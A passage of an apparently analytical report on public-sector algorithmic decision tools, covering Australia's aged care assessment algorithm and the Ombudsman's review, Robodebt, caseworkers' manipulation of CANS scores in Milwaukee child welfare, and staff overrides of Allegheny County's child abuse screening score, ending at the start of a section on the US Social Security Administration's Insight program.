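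By late June the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, had introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. As HelloCare (2026) describes it, assessors could change a result if their clinical judgement indicated it was inaccurate. Notices would have to explain how the tool had been used, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could seek a reassessment. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock joined the opposition in promoting a bill on 2 July. According to the campaigner who organised a later petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

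### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. His harshest finding was that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ..." (quoted in Orange City Life). He also thought it had not understood what framework it was supposed to create. The emails of October 2025 are consistent with this, since officials were still discussing authority less than two weeks before the Act began.

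Anderson also criticised how the department had described its preparation. Public statements gave the impression that trials and consultation had covered the current tool and its rules. The trials and consultation had actually covered earlier versions and earlier legislation, and the department held no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report. In the talking points of October 2025, for example, officials cited the 22,002 assessments as a reason to trust the algorithm, although the trial had supplied data for building a classification and had not tested whether the final one worked.

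The department's main answer to its critics was that clinical judgement still mattered because assessors exercised it while completing the questionnaire. His findings on assessors and their employers weakened this answer, because the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications or made sure that their employers carried out the quality control in their contracts. It also made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to SocialMag. An unqualified assessor's mistake in the interview would directly affect the funding level, and a qualified delegate who noticed a strange result could only look for an error in the answers.

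The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life reports Anderson's view that many results were inappropriate, but he had no measured rate to support it. The investigation's report is therefore much weaker evidence that the algorithm gives people too little funding than it is about how the department planned and supervised the system, for which it is strong evidence.

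Anderson made ten recommendations, including legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against an older person's best interests. The department noted this recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### Robodebt and the recommendations that remained unmet

Critics have often compared the tool to Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. Before Robodebt, officials investigated when tax records did not match the income a person had reported to the welfare agency, and they could ask the person or the employer for payslips before raising a debt. Robodebt removed most of this work. Its software notified people of a mismatch and left them to disprove it. If they did not, it spread their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight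 for six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would seem to have earned A$500 a fortnight all year, and so to owe money. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The aged care tool differs in important ways, since an assessor still gathers the facts and the legal rules prescribe the calculation. It resembles Robodebt in that no official can correct a plainly wrong result.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In its *Government Response*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some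 only in principle. Anderson found that the health department had complied with neither of these two recommendations. The second finding is a little hard on the department, because the whole government would have to set up a national audit body.

The department had less reason not to follow the recommendation to publish the algorithm. In the email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", meaning that it could be explained. The official also noted that the rules did not contain the regression equations for the third layer. The department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but doubted whether outside experts could yet use it to reproduce a person's result. He called the tool a "technological black box", meaning that the department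 had not explained it.

The framework is still only planned, and it would affect more than aged care. The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, is moving towards software that generates a budget after a needs assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, objects that the algorithms in both schemes are unaccountable.

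Even if Parliament restores the override, the agency might fail to implement it. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a report on penalties for job seekers, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined why the employment department had not updated its policies and processes to reflect a change in the law. The department paused one kind of automated cancellation, which had affected 45 job seekers, in September 2024. In aged care, the software matches the rules, so Parliament or the minister would have to act first. The department responsible for aged care would then have to rewrite the manual it issued in October 2025.

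### The department's case for one rule

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently and equitably, so that people with similar needs receive the same funding wherever they live and whoever interviews them. Rae has added that the previous system wrongly allocated A$4 billion. Open Forum accepts that this may well be true, but argues that correcting such errors does not produce a system people can understand and contest.

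The argument has some force. Suppose two assessors each interview ten people with the same needs, and the algorithm puts all 20 at level 3. If one assessor moves half of her clients to level 4 and the other moves none, five people get more funding for reasons unrelated to their condition. Higher levels for some could also mean a longer wait for others. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Officials also do not always use discretion to help those in most need. The housing staff in Boston, for example, favoured their traditional clients.

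But the department could limit inconsistency without forbidding every correction. It could require a written clinical reason and a second clinician's agreement, and compare override rates between organisations. It already planned to monitor overrides and had software that prompted assessors for a reason. Consistency also depends on the interviews. If two assessors score the same memory problem differently, the algorithm will produce different funding levels, and the department failed to enforce quality control, which left this variation largely unchecked.

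### Who should be able to correct a result

On 2 July 2026 Rae announced a concession that let an assessment organisation refer a case to the system governor (under the Act, the head of the department) if it believed on clinical grounds that the tool did not cater for the person's needs. The government announced a further review route on 16 October, and EconoTimes reports that a route for exceptional circumstances should begin in January 2027.

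A central team could apply one standard to all the cases it received, which fits the department's aim of consistency. But it would know less about each person than the assessor who had visited them at home, and the woman with the failing memory would have to wait for a second decision. If assessors referred 1 percent of 200,000 assessments a year, the team would receive 2,000 cases, or almost 40 a week, and each would need a clinician's time. To avoid another launch like the one in November 2025, the department would have to settle the grounds for referral and the deadlines before January, and teach them to assessors. Anderson doubted that the procedure announced in July would be enough.

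A Senate committee took a similar view in an interim report in November 2026. One of its 19 recommendations was to change the law immediately so that a person could intervene at the point of assessment. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* adds that the committee had significant concerns about a mechanism for people with complex needs. The article describes this mechanism as already in place for some weeks, which may refer to the October announcement, since the review route was not due to start until January.

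Senators also argued that the algorithms often underestimate what people need. The Ombudsman's investigation could not confirm this, and the figures on internal reviews come from people who chose to complain. The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priority. It expects to publish the findings and table them in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

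## Wisconsin: one child welfare agency and several unequally supported tools

Caseworkers at a child welfare agency in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, routinely adjusted their answers in a state-mandated assessment to get the result they wanted. Australian aged care assessors could do the same, but the practice is better documented in Milwaukee. A researcher sat in on staff meetings there for two years, and 18 of the 20 people he interviewed recognised that caseworkers manipulated the scores to raise payments to foster parents. Most of the same staff liked another scoring tool they used, which their managers had built and supported with training, specialist advice and meeting time.

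### Eighty meetings and twenty interviews

The agency, called SaintA during the research and now Wellpoint Care Network, is a private non-profit. Wisconsin's Department of Children and Families pays it to manage cases after state investigators have confirmed abuse or neglect. It served about 900 families and 1,300 children. A case manager handled about 20 cases, and a supervisor oversaw six to eight case managers. Courts decide whether a child goes home or is adopted, but caseworkers make recommendations and, in the meantime, arrange services and foster homes.

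*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) covers the first eight months, from August 2019 to March 2020, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) covers the full two years. Saxena explains in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2023) that the first study looked at each tool separately and the second at their combined effect on the agency.

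Devansh Saxena observed 80 meetings. Twenty-five were planning meetings, which last 90 minutes and take place in the first 45 days of a case. The other 55 were permanency consultations, hour-long meetings about finding the child a lasting home, which staff hold after about 5, 10 and 15 months. Both papers also draw on 20 interviews, apparently with the same people, since the job titles and years of experience match. Fourteen interviewees were supervisors or permanency consultants and only two were case managers. The researchers preferred experienced staff because most case managers leave within two years, so the interviews mainly reflect the views of people who supervised or advised those entering the scores. The researchers did not interview parents, foster parents or children.

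Staff used four tools in these meetings. The state also had a risk score for calls to its hotline, but the researchers could not observe its use.

| Tool | What staff enter | What they get back | Who required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) | Scores on 104 items about a child's behaviour, needs and strengths | Mental health services, a foster home level from 1 to 5, and a payment rate | State |
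| Anti Sex-Trafficking Response tool | Warning signs in a child over 10 | Continued monitoring or a compulsory referral | State |
| Legal Permanency Status tool | The team's view of the child's placement and of obstacles to a permanent home | A rating of good, fair or poor | State |
| Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei) | The team's scores for seven aspects of how a child and the caregivers are coping | The change in each score over time | Agency |

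### A needs assessment that also set payments

Academics designed CANS to help the people around a child share what they knew and plan the child's care. They did not intend it to predict anything. Wisconsin later also used the scores to set payments to foster parents. Policymakers thought this would distribute money fairly and reduce costs as children recovered. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 readily identified CANS as the "rate-setting tool".

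A caseworker completes CANS within 30 days of a child's arrival or move to a new home, and again every six months. The scores describe the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. Higher scores mean greater need and lead to more services, a home with better-trained foster parents and a higher payment.

Suppose a boy arrives with frequent outbursts, and his first assessment sets his foster parents' payment at $1,500 a month. They take him to therapy and sports, and after six months the outbursts are rare. Accurate scores would now reduce the payment to $1,100. The foster parents say they can't keep him for that, and the case manager knows another move could harm him. She scores the outbursts as frequent, which keeps the payment at $1,500. But the program also uses the scores to recommend services, so it recommends therapy he no longer needs, and the state's records show no improvement.

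The amounts are invented, but staff described each of these effects. One case manager told the researchers about a child in therapy who was asked why he was so sad and replied that he wasn't. Data specialists at the agency described cases in which the payment kept rising. A supervisor complained that devoted foster parents could receive half as much as others who put in no effort.

Staff raised scores because they thought the basic rate was too low and because good foster homes were scarce. Some foster parents also demanded the same amount for a new child that they had received for a previous one. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to produce a higher payment without attracting attention.

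Staff also altered scores to fit the places available. If the program recommended a residential centre that was full, they changed the scores and placed the child in a group home or foster home that might be poorly equipped to help.

Caseworkers could officially get a family more money by requesting an exceptional amount for costs such as transport, but a supervisor had to approve it. One supervisor said that nobody was likely to think of this until the day before the assessment was due. Caseworkers had another reason to choose the quicker method because the agency's yearly performance reviews counted whether they submitted CANS on time.

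All caseworkers were certified to score CANS, but nobody had taught them what to do when an accurate score threatened a placement. A proper assessment could take hours and included interviews with teachers and others who knew the child. Caseworkers usually had time to speak only to the foster parents, who gained from high scores. More training in scoring would not have changed the caseworkers' workload or the foster parents' interest in high scores.

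Some managers in Milwaukee defended the practice, even though it put false information about children into the state's records. Caseworkers there were in a different position from the Polish job counsellors, who feared their superiors. The programme director said that staff would "bend it however necessary" to make CANS work for people, and eight interviewees did not regard the resulting decisions as unethical or unsound.

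Neither paper measures how far the scores differed from children's real needs. Caseworkers may also have had a reason to score low. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which caseworkers recorded fewer mental health needs than therapists did. Caseworkers had to find a provider and book appointments for each need they recorded, whereas therapists were paid to treat it.

### Trafficking referrals and placement ratings

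The anti-trafficking tool lists signs such as unexplained money or electronics. If a team selects three "at-risk" signs, or a single "high-risk" or "confirmed" one, it has to refer the child to a specialist anti-trafficking team, where a new case manager takes over. Caseworkers can judge whether a sign is present, but not whether the signs together justify a referral.

One case manager worked with a teenage girl who had a long-term boyfriend. Colleagues looked at the list and asked whether he was her pimp. The case manager knew the girl well and did not think she needed a referral, which would have ended a relationship the two had taken time to build. A supervisor on the specialist team said it was receiving many cases that did not need its attention. The state had made referrals compulsory without giving the team more resources.

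Even so, 14 interviewees thought the list taught new caseworkers to notice dangers they might otherwise miss. Their objections to compulsory referral are harder to assess, because a fixed threshold can protect a child whose caseworker is confident but wrong, and the researchers counted neither unnecessary referrals nor missed victims.

Staff took much less interest in the Legal Permanency Status tool. In 35 of the 40 permanency consultations in the first study, they left it to the end and completed it as a formality. They found its definitions vague. A placement could be rated "good" because a court had set a hearing date, even though the child might wait another three years for a permanent home. One supervisor let the consultants score it however they liked.

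### What managers invested in their own tool

The agency built 7ei around trauma-informed care, an approach in which staff ask what has happened to a child before they try to correct the child's behaviour. A team discusses and scores seven topics:

- the child's exposure to trauma
- the effects of that trauma
- the caregivers' understanding of it
- the child's ability to regulate emotions
- the child's relationships
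- the child's sense of identity and purpose
- the caregivers' capacity to help

The team then plans what to do. If the score for emotional regulation falls over time, staff consult a clinical supervisor and agree on further steps. Managers refused to combine the seven scores into one number because they expected staff to manipulate any single measure.

Seventeen interviewees valued the freedom 7ei gave them to discuss ideas. A case manager said it guided her thinking but didn't prescribe what to do. A team that would once have referred everyone to therapy might instead arrange activities for the parents and children in one family to do together.

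The two papers and SaintA's *Trauma Informed Care Positively Impacts Child Welfare Outcomes* (2022) describe several investments around the scoring sheet.

- Training. Case managers and supervisors received extensive training before starting work and throughout their employment. In each team, one supervisor or permanency consultant also learned the scoring rules and led the discussion, so that the others could concentrate on the family.
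- Specialist consultation. Staff could consult a clinical supervisor, a caregiver support specialist, a programme administrator and Bruce Perry, the trauma expert whose model the programme follows.
- Meeting time. Teams used 7ei at all 55 meetings in the first study.
- Changed routines. Staff assessed children for trauma and followed a set procedure for planning each case. Managers linked case notes to the scores and watched how the scores changed.

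The Greater Milwaukee Foundation (2013) gave the agency $450,000 over three years for trauma-informed child welfare work. The grant also paid for outside research, according to an agency statement that PACEs Connection reposted. The $450,000 does not include what the agency spent from its own budget.

The meetings also used a lot of staff time. A case open for 15 months has one planning meeting and three consultations, which take four and a half hours in total, or 22.5 staff hours if five people attend each one. Only part of this time is due to 7ei, because the agency would have to plan the case anyway. However, 11 of the 20 interviewees said the tool added tasks to an already heavy workload.

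Saxena and colleagues do not report how many hours of training staff received. A project at another child protection agency, summarised by CWRP, gives some idea of scale. When that agency introduced a trauma screening tool, staff attended seven hours of workshops. Each district office then had a consultant on site for half a day to a day per week for three months, or about 6.5 to 13 days in total.

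### The authors' framework and one foster child

Saxena and colleagues explain the differences between the tools with a framework of three elements. Human discretion covers professional expertise, value judgments and the rules of thumb people use when information is incomplete. Bureaucratic processes cover resources, administration and training, and the law. The third element, the algorithm, covers the data it uses, the kind of support it offers and the uncertainty of its results. They argue that a tool works well only if its designers balance all three.

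One foster child had a severe mental health crisis every year around the holidays and then needed care day and night, so one foster parent had to give up a job. A permanency consultant knew the pattern and expected the next crisis. The consultant's expertise and concern for the family are part of human discretion. But CANS used only the past 30 days of behaviour, so a calm autumn made the child appear to need less help. State rules tied the foster care payment to that result, and staff had little time to request an exception, so they raised the scores before the crisis began.

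A designer who looked only at the algorithm might add an item for known triggers, which would improve the data. But foster parents would then have a financial reason to report more triggers, and caseworkers would still lack time to check with teachers or relatives. The state could instead pay the family directly for the weeks of intensive care, which would remove one reason to alter the scores.

With 7ei, the team could discuss the trigger in advance and find relatives to help. But 7ei was not connected to foster payments, so the team would still have needed another way to replace the lost wages. The conflict that staff experienced with CANS came partly from a shortage of the money and homes that CANS helped to distribute.

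Saxena and colleagues used the framework to sort what people had told them, and they say that this case study validates it. The study shows only that the framework can organise such evidence, not how much each element contributed to a tool's success or failure.

### How much the investment explains

Staff preferred 7ei, the tool their managers had invested in, but it also differed from the others in many other ways. The agency had designed 7ei around methods its staff already used, while the state had imposed the other three tools. CANS determined payments, and the anti-trafficking tool could lead to a case being taken away from its team. 7ei did neither, so staff had little reason to falsify its scores.

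It also made no recommendations, so there was nothing to override. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that similar training would help an official reject a computer's advice.

The Legal Permanency Status tool is the closest comparison to 7ei. Staff completed it at the same consultations where they used 7ei, and neither tool made predictions. Most staff were still indifferent to it, so experienced colleagues and meeting time were evidently not enough to make a tool useful. But its definitions were vague and the courts controlled many of the obstacles it recorded, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training or specialist advice.

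The choice of interviewees may also have favoured 7ei. Fourteen of the 20 were supervisors or permanency consultants, the groups from which the agency chose its discussion leaders. Case managers who had quit might have been less enthusiastic.

A separate evaluation, *Trauma-responsive child welfare services* (Topitzes, Grove and colleagues, 2019), studied results for 598 children at the agency. Two teams used the whole programme from 2013 to 2016, while two others received only general guidance on trauma-informed care. According to SaintA, 30 percent of children in the programme group returned to their families, compared with 20 percent in the other group. Guardianship rates were 14 and 6 percent, and adoption rates 14 and 4 percent. In total, 58 percent of the programme group and 30 percent of the other group found a permanent home in one of these ways.

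The gap is large, but the study did not assign children at random. With only two teams on each side, one exceptional supervisor could account for part of the gap. The programme teams received the training, assessments, planning procedure and specialist advice together, so the study can't isolate the effect of the scoring sheet. Topitzes and colleagues found no improvement in child safety, a finding that SaintA left out of its summary.

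Staff often cited "the study" as proof that their approach worked, although only the programme director could produce a copy. Their confidence in 7ei may have come partly from managers who told them it worked. Thirteen interviewees were frustrated that 7ei had no legal standing and that they still had to complete CANS. The agency could have made exceptional payments easier to request, since its own supervisors approved them, but only the state could separate foster payments from a child's scores.

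## Allegheny County: a child welfare risk score introduced after long planning

Since August 2016, the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to give reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The county prepared for two years, with open bidding, an ethical review, public meetings, training and two outside evaluations. Between 2016 and 2018, hotline staff overrode about four in ten of the program's strongest recommendations to investigate a family. They can't edit the scores, because the program calculates them from government records, whereas caseworkers in Milwaukee could raise a score by changing their answers.

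### From the call to the decision

The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) says it wanted to miss fewer children in danger, open fewer needless investigations and have screeners use data more consistently (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. The tool is for the other reports, which numbered 11,751 in 2017.

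In a hypothetical call, a neighbour reports that two brothers, aged 9 and 14, are often alone at night. The call screener takes the details and looks up the family in the child welfare files, the court records and the county's data warehouse, which links records from many agencies. She rates the immediate risk and the boys' safety, then runs the tool. For each boy it estimates the likelihood that a court will remove him from home within two years if the county investigates. The estimate draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and birth records, among others. If the younger boy scores 12 and the older one 19, the screen shows only the 19.

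The screener then recommends investigating the report ("screening in") or closing it ("screening out"), and a supervisor decides. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) sets out the rules introduced with the tool's second version in November 2018.

- A score of 18 or more, with any child under 16 in the report, makes an investigation the default. A supervisor can still close the report but has to document the reasons.
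- A score of 10 or less, with every child aged 12 or over, makes closing the report the default. Staff have to override this if they want an investigation.
- In all other cases staff decide without a default.

The brothers' report falls under the first rule. Neither the investigator who visits them nor a judge would see the score, at least under the 2019 rules.

### Two years of planning

DHS invited bids in 2014, received 15 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. DHS held three early meetings with funders and other outside parties, then three open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. In the spring of 2016, Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley and Tim Dare of the University of Auckland reviewed the plan's ethics. They found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate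 than earlier practice.

The county calls this review independent, but Dare had written a paper with Vaithianathan in 2012 on using government records to identify children at risk, which is listed in the bibliography of Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). Their earlier collaboration doesn't make his conclusions wrong, but a reviewer with no such connection would have been a stronger check.

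DHS puts the total cost of developing the first version at $1,185,424. Auckland University of Technology received $500,000 for the method and design, and the consultancy Deloitte received $280,000 for technology. Stanford University received $310,000 to evaluate the tool's effects, and the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates received $95,424 to study how the county introduced it. The two evaluations made up about a third of the total. The county does not list training or its own staff's hours separately.

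The planners also studied existing practice and found that staff had been closing reports about one in four of the children whom the model would have flagged for investigation. Staff had investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, although only 1 percent of those investigations led to a child's removal within two years.

Stanford's evaluators compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. The share of children investigated did not rise, but more of those investigated turned out to need further help. Repeat reports about children whose cases staff had closed did not fall. The evaluators found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, but they could test this for only 11 screeners, too few to detect anything but a very large change. The study did not assign cases at random, so other changes at the agency could also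 have affected the results.

### Training and a larger role for screeners

Before the launch, screeners collected information and supervisors decided what to do with it. Afterwards, screeners also rated risk and safety, ran the tool and made a recommendation, which the supervisor approved or changed. This gave the person who had spoken to the caller a formal part in the decision.

In the training, staff learned how the model worked, how to generate and interpret a score, and when to search for more data. They practised on case scenarios. All 16 screeners who answered Hornby Zeller's first survey, two months after the launch, had completed the training, and 82 percent felt somewhat or very well prepared. In a second survey in February 2017, all 18 respondents said they were adequately prepared, and 94 percent said they understood what the score predicted. Only half were confident that the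 tool could assess risk accurately.

The surveys recorded how well screeners thought they understood the score, not how well they actually understood it. One member of a support team told the evaluators that people often forgot the score was not about the current allegation. Another pointed out that "risk" had two meanings. To screeners it meant an imminent danger of serious harm, but the first version of the tool used it to mean the chance of a later removal from home or a new report to the hotline.

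Some screeners said intake staff should have tested the tool before the launch or had a say in its design. *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, presents the tool as an example of human-centred design. The centre's co-director led the development team, so the paper's account should be read alongside the screeners' complaint.

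Staff influenced the second version. The designers had left the current allegation out of the model because they thought a screener could judge it better, but DHS added it when staff asked. DHS also dropped the prediction of new reports, partly because staff often didn't think the cases it scored highly needed an investigation.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

While the first version was in use, a fault made the program show wrong scores for some families. Database queries returned zeros where a family had a record, so a parent with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the program should have produced, using 11,802 referrals in which staff had a choice. They do not say how many scores were wrong, but most of the displayed scores were right or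 close to right.

Staff investigated 66 percent of all reports that the screen labelled "mandatory", the first version's term for a removal score of 18 or more. They investigated 57 percent of the reports given that label by mistake. The 66 percent includes these reports, so staff must have investigated correctly labelled ones at a somewhat higher rate. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled reports, though they might have investigated some of those families anyway, since they screened in about 45 percent of reports overall.

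The difference was clearer when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators, who could not see the score, then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Staff had apparently used information that the faulty score did not reflect to identify families with serious problems.

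They could do this without noticing the fault. Screeners could still read the correct records in the data system, and they had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. More than 60 percent of those in the second survey rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score, usually because they had already searched them. A screener who has formed a view from accurate records will tend to disagree with a wrong score, whatever she knows about how the program calculated it.

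In the same survey, 83 percent of respondents had at least occasionally seen scores that seemed inaccurate, and nine of the 18 said they told a supervisor when this happened. But the tool did not show the facts behind a score, so a screener could not point to the missing record. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought showing those facts might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged staff from checking the original records at all. DHS later added a way to report surprising scores and acknowledged that its first quality checks had been inadequate.

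The results may not apply to screeners hired after 2016, who never did the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior screeners were more likely to recommend an investigation, and that less experienced screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely. The effect of experience is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the groups. Still, new screeners probably need practice reading the records before they start using the tool.

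### Managers who wanted more agreement

DHS published the results for December 2016 to November 2018, almost the whole life of the first version.

| Score shown | Reports closed without investigation | Share of investigated reports accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" | 39% | 45% |
| High | 53% | 41% |
| Medium | 58% | 37% |
| Low | 69% | 35% |
| No score | 77% | 29% |

The Allegheny staff closed 39 percent of the reports labelled mandatory, even though this required a supervisor's override, whereas Polish job counsellors changed fewer than 4 percent of the categories their program assigned. The Allegheny staff also had far more time, since a typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes, compared with about five minutes for an interview in a Polish labour office.

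The low-scoring reports provide some evidence that staff used their discretion well. When staff chose to investigate one, the agency accepted the family for services 35 percent of the time, not far below the 45 percent for reports they were required to investigate. Acceptance is the agency's own decision, so it doesn't prove that the children were in danger.

Managers were less satisfied, and DHS wrote that its default for high scores, which it called a nudge, had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model. It said it was considering a stronger approach. It had reason to be concerned about the children whose reports staff closed. Many were teenagers with long histories in the child welfare system, and screeners did not think the current allegation looked like abuse or neglect. Hospital records showed that 0.65 percent of children with the highest removal score were treated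 for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with the lowest. The screeners may have been right that an investigation would not help such a teenager, and DHS suggested directing these children to other services.

In late 2017, staff also temporarily lacked the time they needed, because several people had left or were on medical leave and calls had increased. They began sorting reports into piles by apparent seriousness before completing the usual searches or running the tool. Some reports in the "not serious" pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and DHS admitted that it was lucky to find it. The department then gave screeners extra support and began monitoring how long each report waited.

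### What staff knew about the score five years later

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere visited the hotline about five years after the launch and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*). They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and asked staff to think aloud as they decided.

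The tool still caused tension. How much staff relied on it depended on what they knew about the family and what they believed the program could do. They also knew that the score estimated whether a court would remove one of the brothers within two years, while supervisors had to decide whether the brothers needed an investigation now.

Staff formed many of their beliefs about the tool with little help. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), which draws on the same fieldwork, reports that they had "little to no opportunities" to learn about the system or how to work with it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 survey, in which every screener felt prepared. The launch training may have covered the basics well enough for screeners to feel ready, and those who joined later may have received less training. The model had also changed by then.

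Kawakami and colleagues also found that perceived pressure and incentives from the organisation affected how staff used the score. This is plausible because DHS wanted staff to agree with the score more often. A supervisor who must justify closing a high-scoring report, and knows that the department reviews overrides, has a reason to let a doubtful recommendation stand. The override figures show that many supervisors resisted this pressure, but not how often others gave in to it.

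Managers elsewhere have misunderstood why frontline workers disagree with such tools. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three unnamed American agencies. Leaders and developers spoke of "convincing" frontline workers that the tools were valuable, but the reasons they gave for workers' doubts often differed from the workers' own reasons.

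Allegheny's call screeners received authority to override the tool, training at launch and a larger role. The bidding, ethical review and public meetings did much less for them, because these mainly helped managers and outside groups decide whether the county should have a tool at all. Managers learned of screeners' complaints through the evaluations, and some of those complaints led to changes in the second version. The clearest gap is in continuing training. The county paid to rebuild the model, but five years after the launch its staff still had little chance to learn how the score worked.

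### Training people to question a score

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) then looked for a better way to teach people to use such tools. They point out in *Training Towards Critical Use* that most training assumes a correct answer against which to check each decision. A radiology trainee can learn from a biopsy whether the computer was right about a tumour. A screener has no such check, because a child's removal two years after a report doesn't settle whether the report deserved an investigation when it came in.

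They proposed teaching "critical use" instead, in which a person weighs the prediction against information the program doesn't have. In the brothers' case, a screener would recognise that the score of 19 might reflect years of old records. She would then consider what the neighbour had said about the previous night and whether a grandmother had just moved in.

They tested the idea in a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening. Novices who practised making decisions with the tool came to disagree with it in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. The novices' explanations showed that they had used details from the written case histories, which the model could not read.

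The result suggests that practice on past cases can teach some of what experienced screeners know. It doesn't show that the novices made better decisions, since experienced workers can share the same mistakes. The participants also had no queue of waiting calls or supervisor who might question an override, so a trial with newly hired screeners would be a more demanding test.

### Race and the county's replies to critics

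Black children received higher scores than white children on average. Through 2017, 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children scored in the high range. The model does not use race, but it uses records such as criminal history that reflect unequal treatment.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that if the county had let the score decide, the share of Black children investigated would have exceeded the share of white children by 20 percentage points. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and corrected for what they saw as the tool's limits. One worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) thought a prison term ten years ago had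 no bearing on a family's present situation.

The county never proposed to let the score decide alone, so the 20-point gap is hypothetical. Cheng and colleagues also found that the algorithm was more accurate than the workers on the outcomes it was trained to predict. Workers were trying to judge something else, so their lower accuracy on those outcomes does not necessarily mean they made worse decisions.

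DHS instead emphasizes how decisions changed after the tool was introduced. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* credits the tool with reducing the gap between Black and white children's removal rates after an investigation by 73 percent, from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Both findings can be true, because staff who see a score may treat families more equally than staff who don't, and also more equally than if they had to follow the score.

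Critics have raised concerns beyond racial gaps. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks worried that the county might one day automate the decisions, perhaps to save money. In 2022, the Associated Press questioned whether such tools are reliable and whether they might harden racial disparities. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections* is a website that collects criticism of the department. It lists an ACLU article on policy hidden in the algorithm, along with news reports about scrutiny by the US Justice Department and the possible flagging of disabled parents.

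According to an earlier version of the county's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, DHS replied to Eubanks in January 2018 that her account contained "numerous inaccuracies", and it has disputed a later article on racial disparity in similar terms. DHS has consistently said that staff make the decisions, and the override figures support this. But they don't resolve the ACLU's objection, because someone still had to choose what the model predicts and the threshold at which the default applies. DHS set the first threshold to capture as many children as possible at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury, which is a defensible aim but also a policy choice.

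The second version left out public benefits data and most mental health and addiction records. DHS gives technical reasons for this, mainly that the current data no longer matched the older data the designers had used to build the model.

In October 2026 the county said on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that it still used the tool and had advised other places considering similar models. It described the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The version introduced in 2018 predicted removal from home, and the page mentions no change. If the score still predicts removal, a new screener who relied on the county's description would have the same confusion about "risk" that staff reported in the tool's first months.

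## US Social Security: the groundwork before disability decision software

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has a program called Insight that checks draft disability decisions for likely errors. The tools in Poland and Allegheny County, by contrast, gave officials a category or a score before they decided. Agency staff built Insight after more than a decade of work on electronic files, data and written policy. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes this history. Its four authors include Kurt Glaze, the SSA attorney who created Insight, and Gerald Ray, an executive who led much of the earlier work.

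### How officials decide a claim, and why they differ

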